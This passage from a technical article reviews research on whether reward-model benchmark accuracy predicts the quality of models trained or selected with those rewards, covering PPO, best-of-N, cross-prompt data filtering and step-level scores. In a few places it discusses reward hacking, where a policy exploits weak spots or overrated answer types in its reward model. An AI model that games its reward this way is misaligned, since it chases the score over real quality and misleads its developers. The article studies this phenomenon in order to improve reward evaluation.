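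| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. The best trained model scored 44 points above the worst, which means that users would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement over the original Llama model. One of these was Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, which led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time.

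Reward models with similar accuracy on the correctness pairs often gave different training results. The larger InternLM2 model was 3 points more accurate than the smaller one, but the model trained with it scored 31 points lower. Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted results better, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted them better still, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

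With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. It is also the highest correlation among the many measures the team tried, and picking the highest tends to overstate the relationship. The benchmark votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so the correlation may be lower for other users and tasks.

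RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. However, the team deliberately picked reward models that scored high on the RewardBench leaderboard, and small differences among them may mostly reflect noise or tuning to the benchmark. The correlation therefore does not show that higher RewardBench accuracy generally makes a reward model worse.

Malik and colleagues tested a much wider range of reward models. Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning only, generated 16 answers to each question on mathematics, code, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and each reward model selected one answer per question. The quality of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores, which shows that the benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model for this task. Accuracy on its factuality items was the best single predictor of answer quality,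 and accuracy on its mathematics items predicted results in mathematics and code well.

The relationship was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO, then averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. The reward models that suited the Tülu model and scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version. A less accurate reward model led to a clearly worse policy only at the low end of accuracy.

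Some of the most accurate reward models produced poor policies because they were a poor match for the model being trained. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, such as Llama Instruct, or was trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. An implicit reward from a policy's own DPO training avoids the mismatch in starting models, which may have helped Chen, Liu and colleagues.

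Wen and colleagues ran a simulation in which the better answer is always known. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. For each of the 90 combinations, they measured how much true reward a policy gained when optimized for the imperfect version, as a fraction of its gain when optimized for the true one.

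Higher accuracy usually meant a larger gain, but rewards with similar accuracy could lead to very different gains. Accuracy predicted gains from best-of-N selection better than gains from PPO. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with gains on mathematics prompts in best-of-N, but only 0.15 in PPO. Wen and colleagues suspect that different types of prompt affect one another during PPO training. They also ran PPO without a KL penalty, so their policies could drift further than most developers would allow.

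The most informative pairs for best-of-N were a middling answer and a poor one, while for PPO they were a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further and the reward has to score higher-quality answers. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

Benchmarks that ignore differences between users may also fail to predict part of the outcome. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores track the results of best-of-N and PPO significantly more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

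### Why equally accurate rewards can train different models

Wen and colleagues first worked out what would happen if a reward's errors were pure random noise. Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. If their variances are σ_r² for the true reward and σ² for the noise, the expected true reward of an answer is its measured reward multiplied by

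σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

In this case, the fraction of any gain in measured reward that is real depends only on the accuracy a, and equals cos²(πa). This fraction is about a tenth at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%. Two equally accurate rewards would be equally useful, and choosing answers with a higher measured reward would never lower the expected true reward.

The simulation did not follow this pattern. When one model served as the true reward, selecting from more and more answers caused almost no decline in quality, but when another did, quality eventually fell for nearly all the imperfect versions, even though their accuracies were similar. The errors were evidently not independent noise. For example, a reward might greatly overrate a rare kind of answer that appears in few benchmark pairs, but that a policy would learn to write increasingly often during training.

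Accuracy also does not measure the size of the reward margin. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's own answers nearly equal scores. A less accurate reward with more variance can then produce a better policy in the same amount of training.

A policy with a separate raw score for every answer shows why. Raising the score of answer y changes the policy's average reward at a rate of

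π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − average reward ]

Suppose the policy writes a good answer and a bad one equally often. If their rewards are 1 and 0, the rate for the good answer is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If their rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, the rate is 0.5 × (0.51 − 0.50) = 0.005. Both sets of rewards rank the answers correctly, but the second gives a training signal 50 times weaker. With the second set, a KL penalty of the same strength would also hold the policy much closer to the reference model.

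Multiplying every reward by 50 would solve the problem in this example. Scaling would not help if the reward clearly separates a benchmark's good and bad answers but barely distinguishes among the answers this policy writes. The variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward, and a reward model that trains one policy well can train another slowly. A fixed benchmark cannot measure the variance for a particular policy, because the benchmark's answers come from other models.

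Low variance matters less when developers use a reward only to choose or label answers, as in best-of-N and Frick and colleagues' DPO experiments. In reinforcement learning, the smaller margins that Razin, Lin and colleagues measured for implicit rewards may be a disadvantage.

### Selecting answers across prompts

Developers also use rewards to filter training data, for example by keeping the 30% of answers with the highest scores. This requires comparing answers to different prompts, which pairwise benchmarks never do. Raising every score for one prompt by the same amount would not change reward accuracy, but it could put all of that prompt's answers into the selected set.

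Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this kind of selection on 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Random selection gave an average rating of 2.83, and selection by the human ratings gave 3.73. Selection by each of six explicit reward models gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33.

The researchers then adjusted each score by subtracting the reward model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This did not change the ranking of answers within any prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The rating fell most for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the most accurate models on pairwise benchmarks. Its raw scores evidently contained useful information about which prompts had better answers overall.

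A reward model can rank answers to the same prompt more accurately and still select worse answers across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a reward model from Qwen3 1.7B on human ratings. One learned both the average rating for each prompt and the differences between answers, while the other learned only the differences. The second version ranked 76.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.3% for the first, but the answers it selected had an average rating 0.12 points lower.

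They did not test implicit rewards, but the mathematics suggests that these would do poorly. For every prompt, an implicit reward r satisfies

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1

The implicit reward therefore cannot be high for every answer the reference model is likely to give to a prompt. This has a similar effect to subtracting an average for each prompt, which made selection worse for all six explicit models.

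It is unclear how much a model benefits from training on better-selected data. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on data selected with and without the subtraction and detected no difference between the models.

### Scoring single reasoning steps

Ranking complete answers correctly is also weak evidence that a model scores individual steps correctly, because ordinary training constrains only the sum of the step scores. This is why DPO's implicit reward was worse at finding faulty steps on ProcessBench than a log ratio trained at every token.

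*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* also tested what happens when these step scores guide reinforcement learning. The researchers used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. Every run rewarded correct final answers, and some added step scores from one of the two implicit rewards. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, in percent:

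| Starting model | Final answers only | With DPO's step scores | With step scores trained at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 |

DPO's step scores made two of the four models slightly better and the other two worse. The scores trained at every token improved all four, though Llama 3.2 3B gained only 0.1 points.

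With Qwen3 8B, selecting among complete solutions with the two implicit rewards gave almost the same accuracy, 46.7% and 46.8%. But the model trained with the second reward scored 2 points higher, a difference that a test of complete solutions would have missed.

Improving one of the two skills can also worsen the other. The researchers trained Qwen3 0.6B with more weight on either the early or the late tokens of a solution. On one mathematics test, the reward picked a correct solution 46.5% of the time with more weight on late tokens and 43.1% with more weight on early tokens. On ProcessBench, which tests error finding, the late weighting scored 37.2 and the early weighting 40.1. Developers who choose between such rewards by how well they rank complete answers would get the one that is worse at finding errors.
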